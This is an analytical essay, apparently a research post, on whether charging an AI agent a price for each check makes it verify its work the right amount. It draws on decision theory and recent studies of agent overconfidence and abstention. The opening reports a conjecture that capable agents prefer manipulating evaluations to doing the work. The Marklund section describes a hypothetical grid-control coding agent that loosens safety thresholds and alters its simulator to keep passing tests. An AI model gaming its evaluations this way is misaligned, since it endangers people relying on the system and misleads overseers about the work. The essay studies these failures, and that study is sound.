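These routes become more important as agents become more capable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that making an AI more capable can leave its owner worse off over some range, because past a certain point the AI gains more by manipulating the evaluation than by doing the work, even though its objective hasn't changed. The helper is a simple example. An agent that can't build one for less than 0.0048 is limited by the price, while a more capable agent with the same utility function gets around it.

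### Does a price help when the goal is wrong?

The paperclip agent has the right goal, but designers often get the goal wrong too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about how bad the consequences can be. In its model, the designer's true preferences give each outcome a reward, but the agent receives only an approximation, the proxy reward. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

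They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. In their example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is the expected result when a capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences, which they expect to be far worse. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

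Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ attainability

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The theorem uses the highest such chance for any outcome. D measures how far the threshold lies above the bad baseline. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one whose probability is the bad baseline's average plus half its standard deviation.)

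With invented values of 0.5 and 0.001 for those two probabilities, D is about 4 bits. If no particular outcome is attainable with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

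The designer cannot escape this result by adding a price for checks. The theorem covers only objectives that depend on outcomes, and a price seems to depend on actions, but an outcome in this model can be a whole history. In the software example, the outcome includes the logs from testing the code, and therefore the number of logged tests. Subtracting 0.002 for each test produces another proxy reward, and the theorem applies to it too.

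The price also adds very little information about the designer's preferences. It adds none if the designer sets it without regard to them, and at most 32 of the billions of bits required if the designer chooses it carefully and writes it as a 32-bit number. Besides, the agent in the theorem already knows its environment, so it has little left to check.

A price might work differently for an agent that still has to learn about its environment. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited. For any allowance of bits, however small, some proxy and some level of optimisation let the agent do better than the harmless baseline, provided that the policies tied for that baseline are not all equally good in practice. They interpret two common limits on AI training, stopping early and keeping the model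 close to its starting point, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. A high price for checks would also limit how much it learns.

This gives only weak support for a price. The limit in the proof keeps the agent's policy close to a harmless random one and doesn't put a price on observations. The theorem also shows only that a suitable level exists, not how to find it. Unlike the robot lying on the floor, an agent that knows little because a high price discourages checking may still be very good at carrying out a bad plan.

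The main theorem's assumptions offer a better way out, because the requirement is enormous only if every outcome is hard to bring about. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that grouping would not help much if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But suppose the agent can always halt and leave everything else alone. What happens next depends on the environment, so each particular history is unlikely, yet the agent can reach the group of histories that follow halting almost every time. If the designer finds all of these histories about equally acceptable, attainability is close to 1, and the requirement falls from 4 billion bits to about 4.

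The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes, or groups, are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, halting is no more likely to be acceptable than anything else the agent might do, but designers usually know that it is. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that an electricity company whose coding agent does nothing keeps the grid it already had.

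A price on checks takes advantage of this only if it makes halting the best option for the agent. A small price can do that for the finished paperclip agent if it covers everything the agent might do to remove its remaining doubt, since the agent has nothing else to gain. It would not work for the coding agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine running the electricity grid. That agent's reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulation tests, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alters the simulator to keep passing. A price on checks would not apply to either change, because neither is a check.

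The same price might even discourage one remedy that Marklund and colleagues suggest, which is for the agent to keep learning what the designer wants, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. A question to the designer is also a check, so if the price covers questions, the agent has a reason to ask fewer of them and may loosen the thresholds without asking.

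## When does a price make the agent act on poor evidence?

Any price above zero eventually makes the recounting agent stop. The first recount is worth 0.09 to it, so at any price above 0.09 it doesn't recount at all and accepts a one-in-ten chance that the count is wrong.

Whether this is reckless depends on the true cost. Suppose each recount means stopping a production line, and its true cost is 0.15. An agent that halts at once loses 0.1 on average. An agent that recounts once loses 0.16, which is 0.15 for the recount plus 0.01 from the chance of missing an error. Halting at once is the right decision, even in the one case in ten where a customer finds 31 paperclips in the box. But if the true cost is only 0.002 and the designer has set the price at 0.15, the agent still halts at once, and doing so is reckless.

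Recklessness also begins well below 0.09. This table shows what happens at different prices when the true cost of a recount is 0.002:

| Price of a recount | Most recounts the agent makes | Average loss, at the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.0099 | 2 (the right number) | 0.0048 |
| 0.0099 to 0.09 | 1 | 0.012 |
| above 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 |

Any price in the first row gives the best result, so the designer has some room for error. But the agent can still act recklessly when the price equals the true cost. It compares the price with its own estimate of a check's value, and that estimate can be far too low.

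### Looking only one check ahead

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule, which ignores any checks after the next one, can err only by stopping too soon. If making one check and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best policy won't stop now.

Their example, inspired by Wald's test, shows how much an agent can lose through this error. The agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and an uncertain one that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. A successful choice is worth 1, and each simulation of the uncertain option is priced at its true cost, c.

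At first, both options have an expected success rate of 1/2. If the first simulation succeeds, the probability that the uncertain option has the higher rate rises to 2/3, and its expected success rate becomes (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. If the simulation fails, the expected rate falls to 4/9 and the agent takes the known option. So half the time the agent gains 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18, which makes the first simulation worth 1/36, or about 0.028. The one-step agent runs the simulation at any price below that.

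Suppose it succeeds. The agent now prefers the uncertain option, and a second simulation could go two ways:

- With probability 5/9 it succeeds. The expected rate rises to 3/5, and the agent still prefers the uncertain option.
- With probability 4/9 it fails. The expected rate returns to 1/2, and the two options are tied.

The average is (5/9 × 3/5) + (4/9 × 1/2) = 5/9, which is what the agent already had. The second simulation is worth zero by itself, so the one-step agent stops at every positive price.

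The agent could also plan two simulations ahead. It simulates once more and stops if the simulation succeeds. If it fails, the agent simulates again, and switches to the known option if that fails too. The probability of two failures in a row is 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/9. After two failures, the uncertain option's expected rate is 4/9, so switching gains 1/18.

gain from the plan = 2/9 × 1/18 = 1/81

The plan always uses one simulation and uses a second 4/9 of the time, so its average cost is 13c/9. It is worthwhile when 13c/9 is less than 1/81, which means at any price below 1/117, or about 0.0085. The figures are the same if the first simulation fails. The one-step agent is therefore right to stop after one simulation when the price is between 1/117 and 1/36, but reckless to stop there when the price is below 1/117.

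At a price of 0.001, the best rule waits for a lead of five and picks the worse option one time in 33, while the one-step agent picks it one time in three. After subtracting the cost of the simulations, the one-step agent gains about 0.027 over choosing at once, compared with 0.064 for the best rule.

No price makes this agent run a sensible number of simulations. Cutting the price even to a billionth doesn't help. If the designer instead rewarded the agent slightly for each simulation, the next one would always look worthwhile and the agent would never stop.

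Hay and colleagues also tested the one-step rule on problems with 25 uncertain options. Its results levelled off as the cost per simulation fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

One reason to use such a rule is that finding the best series of computations is in general harder than the problem the agent set out to solve. Sezener (2018) explains this in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, a master's thesis that attributes recklessness to too little thinking and "analysis-paralysis" to too much. Once the computation used for planning is counted, an agent that planned its thinking perfectly could easily do worse than one that didn't plan its thinking at all. Sezener still criticises existing measures of the value of a computation for ignoring the effect of later computations.

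Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further simulations as long as they all concern the same option. It makes no mistakes in the example above, because only one option there is worth simulating, and it clearly beat the one-step rule in the 25-option test. It can still stop too early when checks on different options are useful only in combination. Suppose plan A is worth 4 or 6 and plan B is worth 0 or 5, each with even chances. The agent prefers A, which is worth 5 on average. Learning about A alone can't change that, because even a 4 beats B's average of 2.5, and neither can learning about B alone, because B's best value only ties A's average. Learning about both is worth 0.25, because a quarter of the time A is worth 4 and B is worth 5, so the agent gains 1 by switching to B.

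### When a little information is worth nothing

The same difficulty appears when an agent can choose the accuracy of the check it buys. In a variant of the paperclip model, the agent can't repair single errors but can remake the whole batch, which costs 0.3 and is certain to give the right number. Its doubt is still 0.1, so it halts unless something raises its doubt above 0.3. It can buy a scan that reports "right" or "wrong" and is correct a certain percentage of the time.

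A scan that is correct 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. If the scan is correct 60% of the time, a result of "wrong" raises the doubt from 0.1 to about 0.14. The agent would still halt, so the scan has no value. The same is true of any scan with an accuracy below about 79%. Above that, the value rises steadily, to 0.036 at 90% accuracy and 0.07 at 100%.

Suppose the designer charges for each percentage point of accuracy above 50. A perfect scan is worth 0.07 and takes 50 points, so the agent buys one if the price per point is below 0.0014 and buys nothing if it is above. An agent that considered one point at a time would never buy any at any price, because each of the first 29 points adds no value.

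An agent that considers the whole purchase doesn't make this mistake, but it reacts sharply to small errors in the price. If the true cost is 0.0013 per point and the designer charges 0.0015, the agent goes from buying a perfect scan to buying none, and its chance of halting with a wrong count rises from zero to one in ten. But skipping the scan loses only 0.005 in utility, because it also avoids the scan's true cost of 0.065.

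The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth almost nothing even in problems where the agent can adjust its choice gradually. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. Let θ be the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none. The conditions are:

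- There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many possible signals.
- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from 0.
- Some best way of choosing changes continuously as θ rises from 0, and at θ = 0 it picks the same act whatever the signal.

The marginal value of information at θ = 0 is then zero. To see why, write μ(s) for the probability of state s, q(y | s, θ) for the probability of signal y in that state, and d(y, θ) for the act that the agent chooses after y. The expected utility is

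V(θ) = Σₛ Σᵧ μ(s) · q(y | s, θ) · u(d(y, θ), s)

Raising θ slightly above 0 changes the agent's acts and the probabilities of the signals. The change in acts makes almost no difference, because the agent moves only slightly away from a₀, which was already the best act. The change in probabilities hardly matters either, because the agent does nearly the same thing after every signal. This second effect is Σₛ μ(s) · u(a₀, s) · Σᵧ q′(y | s, 0), where q′ is the rate at which the probability changes. For each s, the probabilities of all the signals add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero and the whole expression is zero.

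Suppose an agent thinks a count is equally likely to be right or wrong. It reports a number between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right), and its penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. A signal that is correct with probability 1/2 + θ lowers the expected penalty by θ². That is 0.0001 for a signal with 51% accuracy and 0.01 for one with 60% accuracy, so ten times the edge over a coin toss is worth a hundred times as much. If the designer charges in proportion to θ, a weak enough signal is never worth buying, although a stronger one may be.

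This theorem doesn't apply to the paperclip recounts. Chade and Schlee show that it can fail if a weak signal is occasionally decisive. A recount that catches only 1% of errors usually finds nothing, but when it does find an error, the result is conclusive. Its value therefore rises in proportion to the detection rate, even when that rate is very low. That is why the agent with the blurred camera was willing to make 698 recounts. The theorem can also fail if the agent starts out undecided, because then even very weak evidence is enough to determine its choice.

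Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to problems with infinitely many states and signals, and conclude that its conditions are strong. They also find that information can have increasing returns even where the theorem fails, and doubt that any general result could rule this out. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on how the information arrives, not on what the agent wants. If the condition doesn't hold, the first bit of information has a positive marginal value for some set of payoffs.

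The result also depends on how one measures information and which signals the agent can choose. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average. The first small amount always has a positive marginal value if the agent can pick the most useful signal of a given size, but its marginal value is almost always zero if the agent gets the least useful one.

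This suggests that an agent that can do only a little checking should sometimes check thoroughly instead of always checking poorly. For the agent with the scanner, a 60% scan of every batch is worthless, but a perfect scan of one batch in fifty, chosen at random, is worth 0.07 ÷ 50 = 0.0014 per batch. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) reports a similar result for dividing a limited number of measurements among several alternatives. When there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure all of them equally. The paper also shows that the returns to measurement eventually diminish, once the agent has measured each alternative enough times.

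### Misplaced confidence

An agent can plan its checks perfectly and still be reckless if it underestimates how likely it is to have made a mistake. Suppose the recounting agent believes its error rate is 0.001 when it is actually 0.1. It values the first recount at 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which is less than the price of 0.002, so it stops without recounting. At the true error rate, the recount was worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 45 times its price.

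An underconfident agent instead checks too much. If it believes its error rate is 0.1 when the true rate is 0.001, it plans two recounts, although even the first is worth less than half its price.

Overconfidence causes about 30 times as much avoidable loss as underconfidence here. The overconfident agent loses 0.1 on average, when it could have lost 0.0048. The underconfident one loses about 0.004, when it could have lost 0.001. The difference arises because unnecessary recounts add little loss and the agent soon stops making them, while a missed error loses the full stakes.

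The agent can also trust the check too much. Suppose it believes a recount catches 90% of errors when it really catches 50%. At a price of 0.002, it stops after two clean recounts, thinking its doubt is about 0.1% when it should be 2.7%. It should have planned five recounts.

A designer who knows an agent is overconfident can compensate by lowering the price. At 0.00002, a hundredth of the true cost, the agent that underestimates its error rate would plan two recounts, which is the right number. But the correction works only if the agent is overconfident to the same degree on every task. If it were underconfident on some task, believing its error rate was 0.1 when it was really 0.001, the lower price would lead it to plan four recounts when none was worth making.

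Recent measurements suggest that language-model agents are usually overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models each attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then read each patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimated the probability that it worked. This agent could explore the code but not run the tests. The last column of this table divides the doubt the agents should have had by the doubt they expressed.

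| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Actual doubt ÷ stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 1.9 |

An agent that used these averages to decide whether to check would undervalue a check by a factor of about two to three and a half, much less than the factor of 100 in the invented example. But some cases are more extreme than the averages. Nearly all of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%. A language model can state 100% confidence, which a careful Bayesian reasoner never reaches, and an agent that acted on that confidence would skip a check at any price above zero.

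The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts gave less than a 30% chance. Kaddour and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model it tested on programming tasks.

Seeing the finished work didn't reliably improve agents' estimates of success. On a task involving a browser's dark mode, an agent that had seen only the task and the existing code gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though the differences were not statistically significant. An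 agent that treats rereading its own patch as a good check may therefore be making the same mistake as the one that overrates its recounts.

Evidence about confidence during a task is mixed. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The fall was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones. An agent that relied on these estimates would see more value in checking as the task went on, whether or not anything had gone wrong. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found overconfidence in the later stages of tasks of up to 50 steps, which averaging over all the stages hid. In its tests of four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline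 that used only the current step number.

Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent can be well calibrated about each step and still not know how likely it is to complete the task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, and the errors are independent, it gets them all right about 61% of the time. That rises to 99% if the errors all occur in the same runs, and falls to 50% if no two ever occur in the same run. The chance of failure could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and the value of a final check varies just as widely.

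One response is to correct the agent's stated confidence using a record of how often it was right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this after finding that three ways of asking agents for their confidence all gave figures well above the agents' success rates. The figures were still useful for ranking tasks by risk. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple rescaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01.

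But rescaling doesn't help an agent identify which patches are bad. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, the reviewing agents would have scored the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that gave every patch a 35% chance of success might be right on average, but it would value a given kind of check equally for every patch. Depending on the price, it would check all of its patches or none.

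Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, and Gemini and Claude seemed to get slightly better at telling good patches from bad ones. But this raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. A designer who charges agents for what they spend on checking would therefore discourage the kind of review that gives agents a better idea of whether they need to check.

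Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the outcome. In a text-based household simulation, a fairly small model learned to predict early on which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. It got better at telling hard tasks from easy ones, but the method has not yet been shown to teach a model to reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could better judge which tasks need more checks, but might still not be able to tell whether its current attempt needs another check.

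## Can one fixed price serve tasks with different stakes?

An agent can judge its own work well and still check the wrong amount because the price doesn't suit the task. Whether one price can suit many tasks depends on what kind of fixed price it is. A designer might:

- set the price equal to the true cost of a check, where that cost is the same on every task
- choose a price without knowing which tasks the agent will get
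- choose a price once and keep it while the agent's abilities grow and its checks become cheaper to make.

An agent will check the right amount if the price it puts on checking equals the true cost, as long as it estimates its uncertainty correctly and its utility reflects how bad a mistake would be. A price chosen without knowing the task will usually be too high or too low.

### How much a wrong price loses

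Suppose the true cost of a recount is 0.002 and the stakes are 1, but the designer charges the agent a different amount. The losses below come from the invented paperclip model.

| Price of a recount | Most recounts the agent makes | Average loss, at the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 0.002 (the true cost) | 2 | 0.0048 |
| 0.0002 | 3 | 0.0057 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 0.0092 |
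| 2 × 10⁻¹² | 11 | 0.020 |

A price a hundred times too high multiplies the loss by about 21, because the agent skips recounts that would have caught most of its errors. A price a billion times too low multiplies the loss by only about four, because each further tenfold cut adds about one recount, which adds less than 0.002 to the average loss. A designer who is unsure of the true cost should therefore err on the low side.

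This advice depends on the checks being strong. The blurred camera catches only 1% of errors, so even the first recount isn't worth its true cost of 0.002. The agent should halt and accept a loss of 0.1. If the price is set at one millionth, the agent instead makes up to 698 recounts and loses about 1.28 on average, which is more than the stakes. With good recounts, the same price leads to a loss of only 0.0092.

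The number of checks can also grow quickly in the problem Hay and colleagues studied, where an uncertain option could have any success rate. Their upper limit on simulations rises from 247 to 2,497 when the price per simulation falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

The checks also have to be independent and limited in size. With a low flat price, an agent can still miss a fault that every recount shares, and it can still run a planet-sized check.

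### When the agent's utility includes the stakes

The recounting agent compares doubt × d × L with the price c, so only the ratio of the price to the stakes matters. Raising the stakes from 1 to 1,000 changes its behaviour in the same way as cutting the price to a thousandth of its value. One fixed price can therefore lead to different amounts of checking on different tasks, if the agent's utility includes each task's stakes.

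In the next table, also from the invented model, the price and the true cost are both 0.002. The third column shows the loss when the agent knows the stakes, and the fourth shows the loss when it plans two recounts on every task.

| Stakes | Recounts if the agent knows the stakes | Average loss | Average loss with two recounts everywhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0102 | 1.004 | 98 |
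| 100 | 4 | 0.0084 | 0.104 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0066 | 0.014 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0038 | 3.8 |

An agent that knows the stakes loses only about twice as much at stakes of 1,000 as at stakes of 1. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) finds a similar pattern in a more general problem, where an agent chooses which observations to make before giving a verdict. The paper's lower bound on total cost grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong verdict.

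Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tried this approach with language models. Their agent asks yes/no questions to guess which of 100 animals a player has in mind or to diagnose one of 15 medical conditions. A correct guess is worth 1 and a correct diagnosis is worth 10, but each question has the same price in both. Before each question, the model estimates how much the answer would improve its choice, and stops when no question seems worth the price.

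In one example with a price of 0.05 per question, the agent asked eight questions about an animal and then answered correctly, though it was only 55% confident. In the medical task, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence asked nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis. The agent that weighed questions against their price asked thirteen and got the diagnosis right.

On average, though, the agent running on GPT-4.1 asked more questions on the lower-stakes task at the same price, about 11.5 per animal compared with 8.0 per diagnosis. This may be reasonable, because 100 animals take more questions to tell apart than 15 conditions. A better test is to change the price and compare how much the number of questions changes on each task. When the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash halved its questions about animals, from 8.5 to 4.2, but cut its medical questions only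 from 7.6 to 7.0. The GPT-4.1 agent hardly changed how many questions it asked on either task.

Dong and colleagues also report that their agent did badly at high prices. At 0.20 per question, the Gemini agent averaged −0.96, when asking nothing would have given 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would not expect to do worse than asking nothing, so this one probably overvalued them. The method needs no tuned confidence threshold, but the designer still has to set the price and decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal.

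### When every task gets the same score

When designers train language models on tasks with checkable answers, they often give 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one whatever the stakes, whether the task is a trivia question or a medical decision. An agent that learned to maximise this score, minus 0.002 per recount, would plan two recounts on every task in the table above. It would lose 98 times the necessary amount at stakes of 1,000 and about four times the necessary amount at stakes of 0.01.

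The designer could reduce the damage by changing the price. In the recounting model, the loss from mistakes is proportional to the stakes, so an agent that can't tell its tasks apart does best to treat each one as having average stakes. Suppose half the tasks have stakes of 1,000 and half have stakes of 0.01. The average is about 500, which calls for a price of 0.000004 on the 0-to-1 score. The agent then plans five recounts for every task and loses about 0.0097 per task, compared with 0.0056 if it knew each task's stakes and 0.50 if it always planned two recounts.

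But if only one task in a thousand has stakes of 1,000, the average falls to about 1. The best single price is then 0.002 again, and at that price the agent loses an average of 1.0 on each of the rare important tasks, such as the one involving the pacemaker.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, studied a closely related choice, in which the model can give an answer or say "I don't know" instead of running another check. They gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if

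probability of being right > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, but with a penalty of 100, it should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

They first stated the penalty for a mistake in the prompt to 11 frontier models of the time, which they had not trained on it. As the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models almost never abstained and their error rates stayed about the same. They then trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, each with a different penalty. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when mistakes carried no penalty but −2.36 when each mistake lost 20 points. A copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 under the same 20-point penalty. No copy was best at every penalty. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain from every puzzle, so it would score zero.

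Mohamadi and colleagues tried to make one model handle different stakes by training it on mathematics problems with penalties from 0 to 10 and stating in the prompt which penalty applied. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. A model trained with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. Despite being told the stakes, the model trained on many penalties behaved much like the recounting agent that treats every task as average.

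Other studies have found that models respond more to stated stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one in which frontier models refused more questions as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would maximise their score. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. Dong and colleagues' method similarly makes the calculation a separate step, so it doesn't rely on the model to respond to the stakes unprompted.

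### What if nobody knows the stakes?

A designer may not know how common the important tasks are, or how bad a mistake could be. One cautious response is to choose the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest, but this can lead an agent never to check. If the agent can't rule out that a recount catches nothing, the worst-case loss is 0.102 for one recount and 0.1 for halting at once, so under this rule it should halt. Adusumilli (2022), in *How to sample and when to stop sampling*, dismisses the same rule for experiments that compare two treatments, because it would always keep the existing treatment without collecting any data.

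The usual alternative is minimax regret. Regret is how much more the agent loses than it would have lost had it known the missing facts, and under this rule the agent picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the agent knows only that the stakes of a task lie between 0.01 and 1,000, and has to choose a maximum number of recounts in advance. With the usual recounts at a true cost of 0.002, a maximum of four gives the smallest worst-case regret, about 0.0072, compared with 0.095 for three and 0.0082 for five.

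Computer scientists often use a competitive ratio instead, which divides the agent's loss by what a better-informed agent would have lost. Four recounts also give the best ratio here, with a loss at most about 7.4 times that of an agent that knows the stakes. Both guarantees need an upper limit on the stakes. Any fixed number of recounts leaves some chance of error, so without a limit, the expected loss can grow without bound as the stakes rise.

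In some problems, the agent doesn't need that limit. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a planner who has one study of a policy and can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a second study. The loss from a wrong decision equals the size of the policy's effect, which the planner doesn't know. The planner minimises the largest possible regret by paying for the second study if the estimated effect divided by its standard error is between −τ and τ. The threshold τ is infinite if the study is free and finite at any positive price.

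The threshold doesn't depend on how large the effect could be. A larger effect makes a mistake worse, but it also makes the first study more likely to point the right way, so the worst case is an effect of moderate size. In the paperclip model, by contrast, the agent is no more likely to notice a miscount when more depends on it. Many software tasks are similar, since a bug that could wipe a database may be as hard to spot as one that misaligns a button.

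Epanomeritakis and Viviano use the rule in reverse to find the highest price at which a second study is still worth paying for. They calculate this break-even price, which they call the A-value, from only the estimate and its standard error. They applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the original. The median break-even price was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, because further study was worth far more for a few programmes than for the rest. At a fixed price of $500,000 per follow-up, the rule would justify one for only three programmes. One price can therefore serve many decisions here, because each study's standard error helps indicate how much a mistake might matter.

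Adusumilli applies minimax regret to experiments that compare two treatments, where the experimenter pays for each observation and can stop at any time. The experimenter should stop once the difference between the treatments' average results, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a threshold. In the worst case, this rule picks the worse treatment about 23% of the time. That error rate is tolerable because the treatments in the worst case differ so little that telling them apart would take many observations and a mistake does little harm.

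The price has a larger effect here than on recounts. The threshold rises with the cube root of 1/c, while the worst-case difference between the treatments shrinks with the cube root of c. Each tenfold price cut therefore multiplies the worst-case average number of observations by about 4.6. In Chernoff's result, a tenfold cut adds only a roughly constant number of observations, because the difference between the options stays the same as the price falls.

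The agent may also not know how reliable its checks are. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) considers a tester who knows only that the data come from some distribution in a given set. After each observation, the tester compares the expected loss from stopping with the cost of one more observation plus the expected future loss under the worst distribution in the set. For a recounting agent that knows only that its recounts catch between 50% and 90% of errors, the worst case is 50%, so at a price of 0.002 per recount it would plan five recounts instead of two. Planning five raises its expected loss from 0.0048 to 0.0092 if recounts catch 90% of errors, but lowers it from 0.029 to 0.0125 if they catch 50%.

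*The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) makes no assumption about the distribution of the data and requires the average number of observations to stay below a limit under every possible distribution. The paper proves that this is equivalent to applying the limit to every possible sequence of results separately. A test can't run long on some sequences and offset this by stopping early on others, because the true distribution might produce only sequences on which the test runs long.

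The closest result to a competitive ratio in this literature comes from *On sequential hypotheses testing via convex optimization* (2014). It describes a test whose largest possible number of observations is, except in extreme cases, within a logarithmic factor of what an ideal test would need in the worst case. But the user has to specify the acceptable chance of error first, so the result doesn't help a designer decide how reliable an agent should be on a given task.

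### Keeping the price while the agent improves

A price that suits an agent today may not suit it after further training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how quickly the effect of a fixed penalty can change. In the experiment, a small language model trained on school mathematics problems, receiving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. At the start, the model got about 70% of its answers right, so abstaining had a higher expected score than answering at any penalty above 2.34.

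One run used a penalty of 3, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model passed 75% within 40 training steps, so it never learned to abstain. With a penalty of about 9.4, answering was worthwhile only above 90% accuracy. The model reached at most 80% and stopped answering altogether by step 80.

Whether the lower penalty failed depends on why the designer chose it. If a wrong answer really was three times as bad as a right answer was good, the model was right to answer once its chance of being correct passed 75%. If the designer chose 3 only because it was high enough to make the original model abstain, the penalty stopped working once the model improved.

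A price on checks works the same way. Suppose training lowers the recounting agent's error rate from 0.1 to 0.001 while the true cost of a recount stays at 0.002. A recount is now worth only 0.0009, so the agent rightly stops recounting, and the price does not have to change.

The price does need to change if the true cost changes. Suppose faster hardware cuts the true cost of a recount to 0.00002, but the price remains at 0.002. The agent still plans two recounts when it should plan four, and it loses about twelve times as much as necessary. The price was exactly right before, but now it makes the agent act recklessly, even though the agent is no worse at its job. The price can also become too low, because a more capable agent may find larger and more harmful checks that still count as one.

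### Why a designer might still want a fixed price

A flat price applied to a 0-to-1 score is crude, but it lets the designer predict the agent's behaviour without knowing the task. Hay and colleagues proved a limit under which an agent charged 0.002 per check makes at most 500 checks on average, however poor the checks are. If the utility includes stakes of 1,000, the limit rises to 500,000. An auditor can also verify the charge by counting the checks in a log, but verifying a claim about the stakes requires judging what would have happened if the agent had been wrong.

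A flat price is also hard to distort by exaggerating the stakes. If the agent instead adjusts for stakes that it estimates itself, or takes from a user who calls every request critical, an inflated estimate has the same effect as a lower price. Accurate recounts limit the harm, because a thousandfold exaggeration adds only three of them. But at a price of 0.002, an agent with the blurred camera would go from no recounts to 629 if it believed that stakes of 1 were really 1,000. If each recount truly cost 0.002, together they would cost more than the real stakes.

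The argument against a fixed price is that limiting the number of checks does not limit the harm from mistakes. An agent that checks its work twice before sending a shopping list and twice before changing a pacemaker's software is predictable, but few people would want it to treat those tasks alike. The designer can keep much of the predictability by fixing the price and having a person label the stakes before the task begins, so that neither the agent nor the user can raise the stated stakes later.

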